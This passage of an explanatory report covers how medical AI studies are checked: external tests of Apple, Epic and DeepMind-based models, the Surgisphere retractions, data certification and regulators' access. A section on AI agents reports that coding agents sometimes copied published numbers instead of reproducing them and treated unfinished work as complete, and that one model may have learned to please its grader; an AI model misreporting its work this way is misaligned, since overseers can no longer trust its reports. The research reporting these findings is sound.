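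The training method matters too. Apple's network first learned to recognise when two recordings came from the same person, without being given anyone's age. When Abbaspourazad and colleagues instead used the more usual method, training it to match two distorted copies of the same recording, its error on Apple's own data rose from 3.19 years to 6.60. Karpurapu and colleagues call their network comparable to Apple's, but they had only one pulse per person, so they could not copy Apple's method of training on pairs of recordings from the same person.

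Two later studies come closer to Apple's conditions. *Smartwatch Photoplethysmography-Derived Heart Age* (Xie, Gui and colleagues, 2026) used repeated wrist recordings from watches made by the Chinese company OPPO. The error was 4.95 years in the group used to develop the model, and 5.90 and 4.34 years in two others. Combining recordings helped slightly, reducing the error from 5.40 years with one 30-second recording per person to 4.95 with fifteen. *BCG-FM* (Kjaer, Han and colleagues, 2026) adapted Apple's training method to an under-bed sensor that detects the body's tiny movements with each heartbeat. The error was 3.26 years in a selected group of healthy sleepers.

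The bed study makes Apple's figure more believable, because a different company used a similar method on a different signal and got nearly the same error. But the bed study's authors worked for Eight Sleep, which sells the bed sensor, and some of the OPPO study's authors work for OPPO. Neither study is an independent check of Apple's model.

#### How far the claim is damaged

The Duke and Emory study gives good evidence that nobody can estimate age to within three years from one averaged finger pulse, but Apple never claimed that anyone could. It is much weaker evidence against a model that has months of wrist recordings, and it can't show whether Apple made a mistake. Abbaspourazad and colleagues write that no participant was in both the training and test groups when they estimated age. That separation should prevent the most common kind of leakage, but outsiders can't confirm it.

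A better reason to doubt the 2.46-year figure is that some of the behavioural inputs come from formulas that already include the wearer's age, as Erturk and colleagues acknowledge, so the model may partly be using age to predict age. They accept this because they used age only to check the model and did not plan a product around it. The 2.89-year figure, which comes from the pulse alone, does not have this problem. Erturk and colleagues also say they can't tell how well their behavioural model would work on other datasets, especially those from other companies' devices.

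Apple does not appear to have replied publicly to Karpurapu and colleagues. In September 2026 it announced Health Age, a feature that compares a user's measurements with their actual age (Apple, 2026). In the announcement, Apple lists fitness, resting heart rate, sleep and heart-rate variability among the inputs. It does not mention the disputed model or report the feature's accuracy.

Apple says participants' consent does not let it share their sensor recordings, and Erturk and colleagues give the same reason for withholding their model and code. An outside group could run a new test without the old recordings. It could recruit 300 people with Apple Watches, check their birth dates against their passports, and have Apple's model estimate their ages without being given those dates. Age is one of the few medical labels that anyone can verify this way. With 300 people, the average error would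 be uncertain by less than half a year either way, which is easily precise enough to distinguish an error of three years from one of five.

### Epic's sepsis model at Michigan

Epic sells the software in which many American hospitals keep their records, and its sepsis model runs inside that software. The model looks for early signs of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic had not published the full details of how it developed and tested the model, but researchers were able to test it without rebuilding anything because each customer's computers held the model's scores alongside the patients' records.

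Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the two in *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (2021). They covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. At an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the results were:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
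| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It also added little to what doctors already knew. Only 183 of the 843 cases it found involved patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, so in most of the others staff had already acted.

The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported to its customers. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers calculated the 0.63. They took the highest score from each hospital stay, up to the start of sepsis if it occurred, and a patient without sepsis who stays for three weeks has many chances to get one high score. When they tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next 4 to 24 hours, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.76. They also defined sepsis differently from Epic, so the two sets of figures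 did not measure quite the same thing, although the product's performance was still disappointing.

Epic told reporters that the test was hypothetical because the researchers had left out the tuning that hospitals should do before they switch the model on. It also said the model was meant to find patients whom doctors might otherwise miss. The objection about tuning has some merit if tuning means refitting the model to local patients, but not if it means choosing a better threshold, because the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The second point is hard to reconcile with the 183 patients, who were only 7% of those with sepsis.

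Results from later tests varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Timing seems to explain some of this variation. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), another Michigan team found that the model did no better than chance when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. Once a doctor suspects sepsis, her orders enter the record, and a model that uses the record can base its score partly on her suspicion.

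Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. The first version used the same weights at every hospital, but each hospital trains the second on its own patients, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. Version 2 also uses a widely accepted definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, a large improvement. But most alerts were still false, and the results varied so much between institutions that the study advises every hospital to run its own test.

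The new version addresses several of the weaknesses that outsiders had found, though nobody has shown that the Michigan study caused the redesign. Outsiders could find those weaknesses because customers could see the scores. Local training makes such tests harder to generalise, because Michigan's copy of the model now differs from everybody else's.

### Rebuilding DeepMind's kidney model

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, common in hospital patients and easier to treat if doctors notice it early. In 2019 Google's DeepMind published a model that predicted it from the records of more than 700,000 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The model had an AUC of 0.92 and predicted 55.8% of cases up to 48 hours ahead, with two false alerts for each correct one, according to *Emerging early diagnostic methods for acute kidney injury*.

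The veterans in DeepMind's data were 94% male. DeepMind acknowledged in its paper that the model did worse for women, but with so few women it was difficult to tell why. Outsiders did not have the trained model, so Jie Cao and colleagues rebuilt its main parts for *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems* (2022). They trained their version on veterans' records, as DeepMind had, then tested it on other veterans and on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, where the numbers of men and women were more even. The university describes the project in *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*.

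The rebuilt model did worse for women in both places. For milder kidney injury, its predicted risks did not match how often women developed the condition. For severe injury, it ranked women by risk less accurately than it ranked men. Its training data may have included too few women, so Cao and colleagues trained it further on the university's patients. This largely closed the gap between men and women at the university hospital, but the gap remained among veterans.

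A shortage of women in the training data therefore can't be the whole explanation. Female veterans may have different illnesses from other women, or the department's records may describe them less well. The rebuild can't show whether either is true, and its exact figures don't apply to DeepMind's model because it copied only parts of it. But DeepMind had already reported the same weakness, so Cao and colleagues probably didn't create it by rebuilding the model badly.

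Other researchers have had different results. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* trained models on intensive-care patients of one sex and tested them on the other. After correcting for how common kidney injury was in each group, it found no problem whichever sex the models were trained on. The models were different from Cao's and the patients were sicker, so this doesn't contradict Cao's finding, but it suggests that kidney injury is not inherently harder to predict in women. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, tested another kidney model in six American health systems and attributed its loss of accuracy to differences in risk factors between populations.

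Commercial models can also perform worse on other patients. Epic also sells a tool that predicts kidney injury, and when researchers at a Boston hospital group tested it on their own records, it performed less well than in Epic's internal tests (Mass General Brigham's *Commercial AI Tool Moderately Successful at Predicting Hospitalization-Related Kidney Injury*).

### Which check matters more

Some researchers think external validation matters much more than reproduction. Karpurapu and colleagues, for example, write that releasing code and synthetic data is no substitute for a test on real, independent patients. A hospital wants to know whether a model will work on its own patients, and it can't find out by rerunning the developer's analysis on the developer's data. The Michigan test would have been just as useful to Michigan if every number Epic reported had been correct. External validation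 can also expose some errors, such as leakage, that a reproduction would repeat.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argued in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023) that success at one outside hospital doesn't guarantee success at the next, or at the same one two years later. They want each hospital to test a model before using it and to keep testing it afterwards. The results for the second version of Epic's model support their argument, since its accuracy was quite different across four health systems.

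An external test can show that a model fails without showing why. Karpurapu and colleagues suspect that Apple's model relies on peculiarities of Apple's participants, but write that they can't examine this without the model or the data. If they had Apple's recordings, they could keep one averaged pulse per person, train their own network on those pulses and see how far the error rose. An error near five years would suggest that the amount of recording explains the gap. They could also look for leakage directly.

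When a model fails on other patients, the remedy depends on the cause. If the original study has leakage, the journal should correct it and other researchers should stop building on it. If the new hospital's patients are different, retraining may be enough. If the outsiders rebuilt the model badly, neither the developer nor the hospital has to do anything. A successful external test can also miss an error, because a model may work acceptably elsewhere even though the original paper exaggerated its accuracy.

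A hospital deciding whether to buy a model should test it locally first, and a bad result is reason enough not to buy it. The original data are more useful for checking a disputed scientific claim, such as Apple's. But external tests are usually cheaper and don't require anyone's consent, so it makes sense to run them first and treat a large, unexplained mismatch as grounds for requesting the original data.

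### How access revealed the cause of a racial bias

Ziad Obermeyer, the researcher who complained to Congress about slow access to federal data, led a study that found racial bias in commercial software and identified its cause. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more nursing support and easier appointments. The researchers had records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from a large teaching hospital that used the software. They had the software's inputs, its risk scores and what happened to each patient afterwards. They also knew what the developer had trained the software to predict.

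With the scores and the outcomes, the researchers could compare Black and white patients who had the same risk score from the software. The Black patients were sicker. At the score where the hospital automatically considered people for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above that score. If the software had treated equally sick people equally, Black patients would have made up 46.5%.

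The software did not use race as an input. The cause was the label, because the developer had trained the software to predict how much each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient would be. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an external validation that compared its predictions with actual costs would probably have passed it at many hospitals.

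Obermeyer and colleagues tested this explanation by training their own models on the same records. When a model predicted total costs, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group. When it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses, they made up 26.7%. The researchers then contacted the developer, which repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and found the same bias. Together, the researchers and the developer changed the software to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

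The researchers could do this without the developer's training data because the hospital, a customer of the developer, held the inputs, the scores and several kinds of outcome for the same people. With the scores alone, they could have seen that the software selected few Black patients, but not whether Black patients were less ill. If costs had been the only outcome available, they would have found almost nothing wrong.

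## Verification before a journal publishes

Most of the checks described so far took place after a study was published, when doctors might already have acted on it. A journal can ask for a check earlier, while the authors still want their paper accepted and can correct a mistake without a public notice.

Ordinary peer reviewers are poorly placed to verify these studies. A journal usually sends a manuscript to two or three unpaid experts, who have a few weeks to reply and typically spend several hours on it. They read the manuscript, its supplement and perhaps a reporting checklist the authors filled in. For a medical AI study, they seldom get the patients' records or a working copy of the model. Some authors link to their code, but nobody can reproduce a study's results from code without the data. Checklists remind authors of details they might forget, but Wu and colleagues point out that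 authors can fill them in wrongly.

A reviewer can ask whether any patient's scans are in both the training data and the test set, but can't check the answer. An independent investigator with controlled access could check it by comparing the patient identifiers before the paper is published.

Some studies may be impossible to check later. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) cites a review that counted more than 4,600 studies of language models in clinical medicine between January 2022 and September 2025. About 66% of the models in those studies were ChatGPT or related OpenAI systems, most of which run only on the company's servers. Once the company retires a version, outsiders can't rerun a study that used it, even if they have the data.

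### The Surgisphere papers

On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of Covid-19 patients who had taken chloroquine or hydroxychloroquine, two malaria drugs that many doctors were trying against the disease. It described about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents, and linked the drugs to more deaths and heart-rhythm problems. The records supposedly came from a database run by Surgisphere, a small American company whose chief executive, Sapan Desai, was a co-author. Three days later, the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of a large trial. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had already published a paper from the same database, on heart disease and blood-pressure drugs in Covid patients.

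Outsiders found problems without seeing the data. The *Lancet* paper reported more Covid deaths in Australia than the country had officially recorded. Hospitals that the *Guardian* contacted in Melbourne and Sydney had never heard of Surgisphere.

Desai's co-authors on the *Lancet* paper then commissioned an independent audit. Surgisphere refused to give the auditors the full dataset, citing client agreements and confidentiality. The co-authors wrote in their retraction statement, quoted in *Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification*, that the auditors "were not able to conduct an independent and private peer review". Both journals retracted their papers on 4 June, 13 days after the *Lancet* study appeared.

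Surgisphere's excuse was plausible, because real hospitals do forbid companies to pass on their records. An honest company could give the same reason for refusing auditors a copy of everything. Surgisphere would have found it much harder to refuse a request to inspect the records on its own computers. But to rule out invented patients, the auditors would also have had to ask some of the 671 hospitals whether they had supplied the records. The *Guardian*'s reporters did roughly this by telephone.

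### Why an author's word is weaker than an outside check

Since September 2020, *The Lancet* has required more than one author to declare that they have directly accessed and verified the data. If academics and a company have worked together, at least one of those authors must be from the academic team. The editors also promised to find a reviewer who knows the dataset when a study uses large collections of routine records.

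This rule might well have stopped the Surgisphere papers. When the *New England Journal of Medicine* paper was retracted, its academic authors admitted that not all of them had been given the raw data, so they could not honestly have signed. The rule also costs almost nothing, and authors usually understand their data better than any outsider.

An author who signs a declaration that she has accessed and verified the data wants the paper published, and the journal doesn't see what she did. She may have traced fifty patients back to their hospital files, or only opened a spreadsheet and found that it looked sensible. In either case she could truthfully say that she had accessed the data, and might believe that she had verified them. A second author's signature adds no protection if both authors looked at the same invented spreadsheet. An outside verifier has less reason to be lenient, and can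 give the editor a report of the analyses she ran and their results.

### Certificates for confidential data in France

Economists often work with tax, employment and health records that they can't publish. Pérignon, Gadouche and colleagues (2019), in *Certify reproducibility with confidential data*, proposed that a trusted third party should certify results from such records. Two French economists, Christophe Hurlin and Christophe Pérignon, founded a non-profit agency called cascad that year to do this. It works with CASD, the national centre where approved researchers use confidential government data. CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* describes a process with four steps:

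1. The authors send cascad their paper, their code and a file that lists the datasets and software versions they used.
2. CASD sets up a temporary virtual machine with the code and the confidential data.
3. A cascad employee, accredited by the national committee on statistical confidentiality, runs the code and checks the tables and figures against the paper.
4. cascad sends the authors a certificate, and the paper and code go into a public archive unless the authors have arranged otherwise.

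The process takes 15 to 30 days. cascad charges €500. CASD pays for the secure machine for a project's first certificate request, and the machine costs €2,000 for each later request. CASD then seals and archives the whole environment, including the data, so that anyone settling a later dispute can examine exactly what the verifier used.

The verifier gets the data from CASD, so the authors can't hand over an altered file. A medical journal would need the same arrangement with a hospital. That arrangement would not have worked with Surgisphere, because the company supplied the data and its chief executive was one of the authors.

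According to Times Higher Education's *Data police force will help clean up research*, authors can submit the certificate with their manuscript. Hurlin and Pérignon (2020), in *Reproducibility Certification in Economics Research*, argue that this strengthens peer review without burdening the journal. But authors decide whether to request a certificate, and those who fail can presumably submit without one, so an editor learns little from its absence. Authors may also change their analysis during peer review, and an earlier certificate would then no longer cover the paper.

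Both problems disappear if the journal orders the check and receives the report. Pérignon (2024) explains in *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility* that cascad has done about 80 such checks for two economics associations. The verifier lists every discrepancy, but the journal's data editor decides whether the paper passes, because the verifier may not know which differences are serious in that field.

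#### How often checks fail, and what they cost

CASD reports more than 30 certifications on its data but not how many attempts failed. Pérignon cites earlier studies in economics and finance in which 14% to 52% of attempts to reproduce results succeeded. The others failed mostly because code, data or instructions were missing or the code had bugs. In a separate project, 168 research teams answered the same six questions using the same 720 million financial transactions. When cascad reran their code on the raw data, it got exactly the same results only 52% of the time. Some of the differences may have been tiny, but these teams knew they were taking part in a study of research methods.

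Pérignon also reports an estimate of the cost of checking every paper in 12 leading economics journals. The average would be $763 per paper if each journal had its own team, or $330 if all 12 shared one. At the lower price, a journal with 200 papers a year would pay $66,000. Checking a medical AI study would probably cost more, since the verifier may need graphics processors and storage for thousands of scans.

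Sharing the work of verification would also be harder in medicine. By one count, 134 articles in 91 journals were based on CASD data. Without cascad, each journal would have needed its own permission to see the data. Because CASD holds data from 378 sources, one accredited agency can serve all the journals. Hospital records are spread over many institutions with their own lawyers and computers, and a verifier approved by one hospital may have to start again at the next.

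Data centres can reduce the work of verification by making researchers prepare for it from the start. Guimarães writes in *Reproducibility with confidential data* that the Portuguese central bank's data laboratory wants to produce a reproduction package automatically while researchers do their analysis. A hospital could make such a package a condition of access to its secure research environment.

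### The American Economic Association's checks

The American Economic Association (AEA) publishes several leading economics journals and employs a data editor, Lars Vilhuber, to check papers before they appear. Its *Data and Code Availability Policy*, last revised in February 2026, requires authors to publish their data and code. If they can't publish the data, they must still publish the code, keep the data for at least five years, help people who want to repeat the study, and explain how an outsider could get access, including the expected cost and waiting time. Authors generally may not offer data "upon request" if they would decide on the requests themselves, which would rule out many of the data-sharing promises common in medical journals.

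Authors also tell the data editor whether the editor or an outside verifier can have a private copy of the data. If neither can, the AEA may use someone who already has access to the same data. AEA's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications* requires this person to have had no part in the research and to declare any conflicts of interest. The verifier must work from the written instructions and can't ask the authors for code or advice, except what is needed to access the data. This is a stricter test than getting the code to run, because it also shows whether the instructions are enough for an outsider to repeat the work.

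The AEA Data Editor has received about 2,790 manuscripts since 2018 and produced 4,470 reports on them, or about 1.6 per manuscript. His laboratory at Cornell University now handles roughly 400 articles a year. Undergraduates do almost all the checks after about 20 hours of training, which suggests that journals don't need senior scientists to do them. The work does take patience, because running the authors' code "almost always involves some debugging", according to the Labor Dynamics Institute's *AEA Jira workflow*.

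Papers with confidential data are still hard to verify. The AEA Data Editor's *Requesting External Reports* describes sending them out for a full check only "occasionally". The association is also likely to cut the data editor's budget, so funding isn't secure even for a well-established scheme.

### What medical and AI journals ask for

Medical journals' rules on data and code mostly concern what authors offer readers after publication. Leading journals require a data-sharing statement for clinical trials, but authors can comply by stating that they will not share their data. *The BMJ* announced in 2024 that it would also require authors to share their analysis code. Such a rule helps reviewers who want to read the code but doesn't give them access to hospital records.

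In 2009, the journal *Biostatistics* appointed an editor to rerun authors' analyses on request and marked the papers that passed. But authors had to volunteer and supply the data, so the scheme was of little use for confidential records.

A rule that requires only a statement about data can leave large gaps in what authors share. STM's *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals* describes an audit of papers in *Science*. Every paper had a data statement, and 69% shared data online or in a supplement, but many authors left out code that others would need.

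AI conferences publish much of the field's technical work. The guidelines of NeurIPS, one of the largest, don't require authors to release code, and reviewers can't reject a paper just for lacking it unless the code is central to the contribution. Authors do have to offer some reasonable way to reproduce or verify the results, such as a detailed description or access to a hosted model, which they may limit to registered users. Controlled access would therefore satisfy the guidelines, but a detailed description that nobody has tested might too.

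### Material that only reviewers can see

Some authors give reviewers access to material they can't release publicly. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that advises hospital doctors on the next step in a patient's care, such as changing a dose. They trained and tested it on MIMIC, the Boston hospital records. A public hospital has used the model to draft notes for more than six months, and contracts with that hospital's network prevent them from releasing the model, the prepared patient records or the doctors' assessments. They submitted their code, the prepared records and the assessments as anonymous supplementary files that only the conference's reviewers and organisers could see.

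They also report that a researcher with no part in the study reproduced it using ordinary AI coding agents, with only the paper and its appendix as a guide. Once the researcher had access to MIMIC, rebuilding the whole process, from extracting the records to training and testing the model, took less than a day.

If this is right, a careful description can largely replace withheld code, at least when the original records are available under controlled access. But Nagar and colleagues don't name the researcher or give the rebuilt model's scores, so readers can't tell how closely it matched the original. The evidence would be much stronger if the researcher had published a short report with the scores and the logs.

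Even if investigators reproduced the published scores exactly, the main comparison would remain open to doubt, because another language model wrote and marked the test. The new model scored 84.9%, against 77.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Nagar and colleagues had used the same marking system to train their model, which may have learned to give answers that the system scores highly. Repeating the test would not show whether the system judges medical answers well. When doctors compared answers without knowing which model had written them, two orthopaedic surgeons preferred the new model to GPT-5 in 85.6% of cases, but two family doctors did so in only 48.0%.

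Sharing files only with reviewers also works poorly for patient data. Each reviewer of the prepared MIMIC records would have needed PhysioNet's approval. Hospitals want to know who sees their data, but many journals promise reviewers anonymity. A named verifier who works for the journal would solve this. She could sign the hospital's contract and send her report to the editor, and the reviewers could read it without seeing patient records or giving their names.

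### AI agents that rerun published studies

Verification is expensive mainly because people have to do it. In Pérignon's experience, the slowest task apart from getting access to the data is rebuilding the software the authors used. AI agents, which are language models that can run programs, read the results and decide what to try next, now do much of this work. Three trials in 2026 tested how well they do it.

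| Trial | What the agents received | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Social science, 54 papers | Code and data that people had already got to work | 93.4% of tasks; every task in 78.0% of papers |
| Cancer registry, 20 papers | Paper and data, but not the authors' code | 77.4% of 2,190 claims |
| Machine learning, 34 papers | Code, data and trained model | 41% of papers |
| Machine learning, 33 papers | Code and data, but no trained model | 27% of papers |
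| Machine learning, 33 papers | Data, but no code | 15% of papers |

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) ran the first trial, reported in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*. Many of the original studies' files had missing packages or pointed to folders on someone's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code, the better of the two agents, fixed these problems every time without help. OpenAI's Codex gave no answer to 17.8% of the tasks. Because the researchers had mostly chosen results they could reproduce themselves, the figures measure what an agent can do with good materials, not how reliable social science is.

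Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) report the test closest to medicine in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*. They had an agent write new code for studies of a large US cancer registry, and counted a number as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published one. The agent failed on 420 claims. The researchers attributed 251 of these failures to the data, often because the registry had changed since the study and the old version was no longer available. They attributed only 48, about 2% of all the claims, to the agent's own mistakes. A hospital that gave the agent a frozen copy of the right data might see far fewer failures. But people had to use expert judgement to find the 39 data tables and 40 manuals and other documents that the agent needed.

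In the third trial, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 100 NeurIPS papers, with enough computing time for each. The agents mostly failed, even with everything they needed. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so the agents tended to give up early or treat unfinished work as complete. The NeurIPS papers resemble medical AI studies more than tables of cancer rates do. Stronger models have appeared since, so the success rates probably understate what agents can do now.

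#### Agents that copy the answer

An agent that can't reproduce a result may report the published number anyway. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. When the agents had only the research files, they recognised all ten as impossible. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's success rate on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because they sometimes took the expected number from the text. When the researchers also told the agents to look for analyses that agreed with the paper, Claude Code's rate was 70.0% and Codex's was 60.0%. For Claude Code, having the paper seems to have been enough to cause the drop.

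A journal can guard against this by giving the agent the code and data but not the results, and having a separate program or person compare the numbers. Checking before publication also helps. In another test, both agents scored 100% when they could see published papers' titles and author names, but 88.9% and 76.5% when the researchers removed them. The agents may have recalled or looked up some of the answers, which they couldn't do for an unpublished paper.

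The journal should also keep a complete record of what the agent ran. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can leave behind the same files whether it reproduced a number or only wrote plausible code. Only 38% of the research systems it surveyed come with the random seeds and logs needed to tell which happened. Salunkhe and colleagues had another language model grade each attempt from its logs and outputs, and ignore the agent's own assessment of its results. The grading model mostly agreed with human graders about which papers the agents had reproduced.

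#### Second opinions and false alarms

Agents can also attempt a reanalysis. Liu and colleagues had several agents change one choice at a time in the cancer studies, such as which tumours to include, and check whether the conclusion still held. The agents flagged 55 of the 579 findings that the first agent had fully reproduced. One author, a medical expert, examined ten of the flagged findings and concluded that in nine, the agents had not found a serious problem based on a defensible alternative choice. The tenth, about whether cancers in the nasal cavity explained a rise in a rare melanoma, needed a statistician.

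An editor who sent every flag to the authors would therefore mostly waste the authors' time. Still, an expert can check ten short lists of possible weaknesses with much less work than doing ten reanalyses from scratch. A sample of ten is also too small to show how many of the other flags were worth following up.

#### Agents inside a secure research environment

Most of the strongest agents run on their developers' servers, so using one on patient records normally means sending data to a company. A hospital could instead install a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. Salunkhe and colleagues did this with three of their four agents, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was the best overall. The hospital would need graphics processors, and it would have to treat the agent's logs as confidential, because an agent that prints a few rows of data to find a bug copies patients' records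 into its log.

Another approach could follow OpenSAFELY's design. An agent on an outside server could rebuild the software and repair the code using invented patient records. A person could then submit the finished code to run on the real records, so the agent would never see them. This approach suits coded medical records better than scans.

Using an agent may save less than expected. Salunkhe and colleagues allowed each paper at most 96 hours on a high-end graphics processor, which they priced at $2 an hour, so the computing for one attempt would cost at most $192, plus the cost of running the agent. But a French project pays €2,500 for its second certificate, and only €500 of that goes to cascad for the verifier's work. The other €2,000 pays for the secure machine, which an agent would also need. Prices don't always match costs, and cascad has public funding, but these prices suggest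 that cheaper secure environments would save at least as much as cheaper verifiers.

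## Access for regulators and health systems before clinical use

A journal that rejects a paper cannot stop the company from selling the AI system, but regulators can block the sale and hospitals can decline to buy. Regulators can also demand material that independent investigators can only request, although regulators publish little of what they see.

### What the EU's AI Act lets officials see

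In the European Union, most medical AI products need a certificate from a notified body, a private firm that a government has authorised to check products. The EU's medical-device rules let makers of the lowest-risk devices certify themselves, but software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally belongs to a higher class. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, treats software that needs such a certificate as high-risk and adds requirements on data, testing and human oversight. The notified body checks them in the same procedure as the medical-device rules. Annex VII of the Act sets out its access in stages:

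1. It reads the company's technical documentation, which has to describe the data and include dated and signed test reports.
2. Where its task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, if necessary through a remote connection. ("Validation data" here means cases that developers use to tune a model, and has nothing to do with external validation.)
3. It can ask for more evidence or more tests, and has to run its own tests if the company's are unsatisfactory.
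4. If every other reasonable method has failed, it can request the trained model, including its parameters.

Market surveillance authorities, the government bodies that police products on sale, have the same right to the data. They can also demand the source code, but again only if other methods are not enough. Everyone involved must keep trade secrets confidential.

A notified body that has the datasets could compare patient identifiers and find overlap between training and test data, which ordinary peer reviewers can't see. It has no specific right to the hospital's own records, so it could still miss wrong labels, excluded patients and invented patients. The right to the datasets is also of little use if the company no longer has them. Companies must keep their technical documentation for ten years, but that duty doesn't explicitly cover the datasets, and a hospital's licence may require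 the company to delete its copy. A notified body could avoid this problem by asking for proof that the hospital has kept a frozen copy.

These powers do not yet apply to medical devices. The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025, and EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The European Health Data Space, a separate law on the use of health records, also takes effect in stages.

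| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts emergency patients (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices (originally August 2027) |
| 26 March 2029 | Health Data Space permits for most data, including patient records |
| 26 March 2031 | Health Data Space permits for genomic, clinical-trial and research-cohort data |

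A product already on sale when the AI Act's rules start is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. Medical devices could also become exempt from most of the rules. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements don't apply directly, leaving it to add AI requirements later under the medical-device rules. Manufacturers complain, with some reason, that two overlapping laws mean duplicate paperwork. But the medical-device rules do not spell out the same right to training and test data, so if lawmakers accept the proposal, they should add that right to those rules.

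The public will see much less than the notified body. The Act's public database covers stand-alone systems but not medical devices. The medical-device rules require a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk class, which excludes most AI software. MyBusinessFuture, a German business site, complained that Europe had no public list of AI medical devices like the American one. It noted that parts of EUDAMED, the EU's device database, would become mandatory in May 2026, but did not expect them to give a full overview of AI products.

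### Permits from the European Health Data Space

Under the European Health Data Space, each EU country has to set up a health data access body. Anyone, including people outside government and academia, will be able to apply to it for a permit. The permitted purposes include testing and evaluating algorithms, such as those in medical devices.

The access body has three months to decide on a complete application and can extend this by three. The hospital or other data holder then has three months to supply the records, which the access body can also extend by three. An applicant may therefore wait six months to a year even if everyone meets the deadlines. She works in a secure research environment and can take out only results that contain no personal data. She must make her results public within 18 months of finishing.

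The investigator's legal duty to publish results helps verification, because a hospital can't use a contract to suppress a bad result. The legal deadlines would also be an improvement, because some data holders never answer requests.

A permit covers data but not the developer's model. With a permit, an investigator could test a product that its maker has agreed to supply, or one that a hospital has already run on the same patients. To reproduce a private study, she would still need the developer's cooperation. Some of the original patients might also be missing from the data, because people can opt out of having their records used this way. An access body can refuse an application if it sees a serious risk to trade secrets that no safeguard would remove, and developers who hold data will probably argue that such a risk exists.

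### What the FDA receives and publishes

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI devices through the 510(k) procedure, which requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Clearance does not mean the product improves patients' health, as AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* points out.

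A typical application to the FDA describes the model, the patients whose data the company used, the test and the results. Reviewers can ask questions and demand more data, but they usually work from the company's own reports, and the company normally keeps the source code and trained model. Makers of the highest-risk devices must also submit tabulated data on every patient in their clinical studies, and inspectors can visit the trial sites and compare the data with the hospitals' records. That comparison would catch fabricated patients, but the FDA rarely makes it before clearing a product under 510(k).

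The FDA normally publishes its decision letter and a short summary for each device it clears, and the company writes the summary under 510(k). These summaries often leave out the study design, the size of the training set or the patients' sex and ethnicity. They don't contain the predictions and labels that would let an outsider recompute the results. Some hospital software never reaches the FDA, and Epic had no FDA clearance when it sold the sepsis model that performed badly at Michigan.

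#### 1,357 devices and 34 trials

On 19 August 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues published a study in *PLOS Digital Health* of every AI device the FDA had authorised up to 5 December 2025. They took the devices from the FDA's database and an American College of Radiology catalogue, then looked for matching trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American trial register, and for publications in PubMed, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026). 2 Minute Medicine's *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* gives the main results:

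| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| With trial results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
| With a matching peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Even the three studies of patient outcomes had modest sample sizes and covered few regions, according to The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes*.

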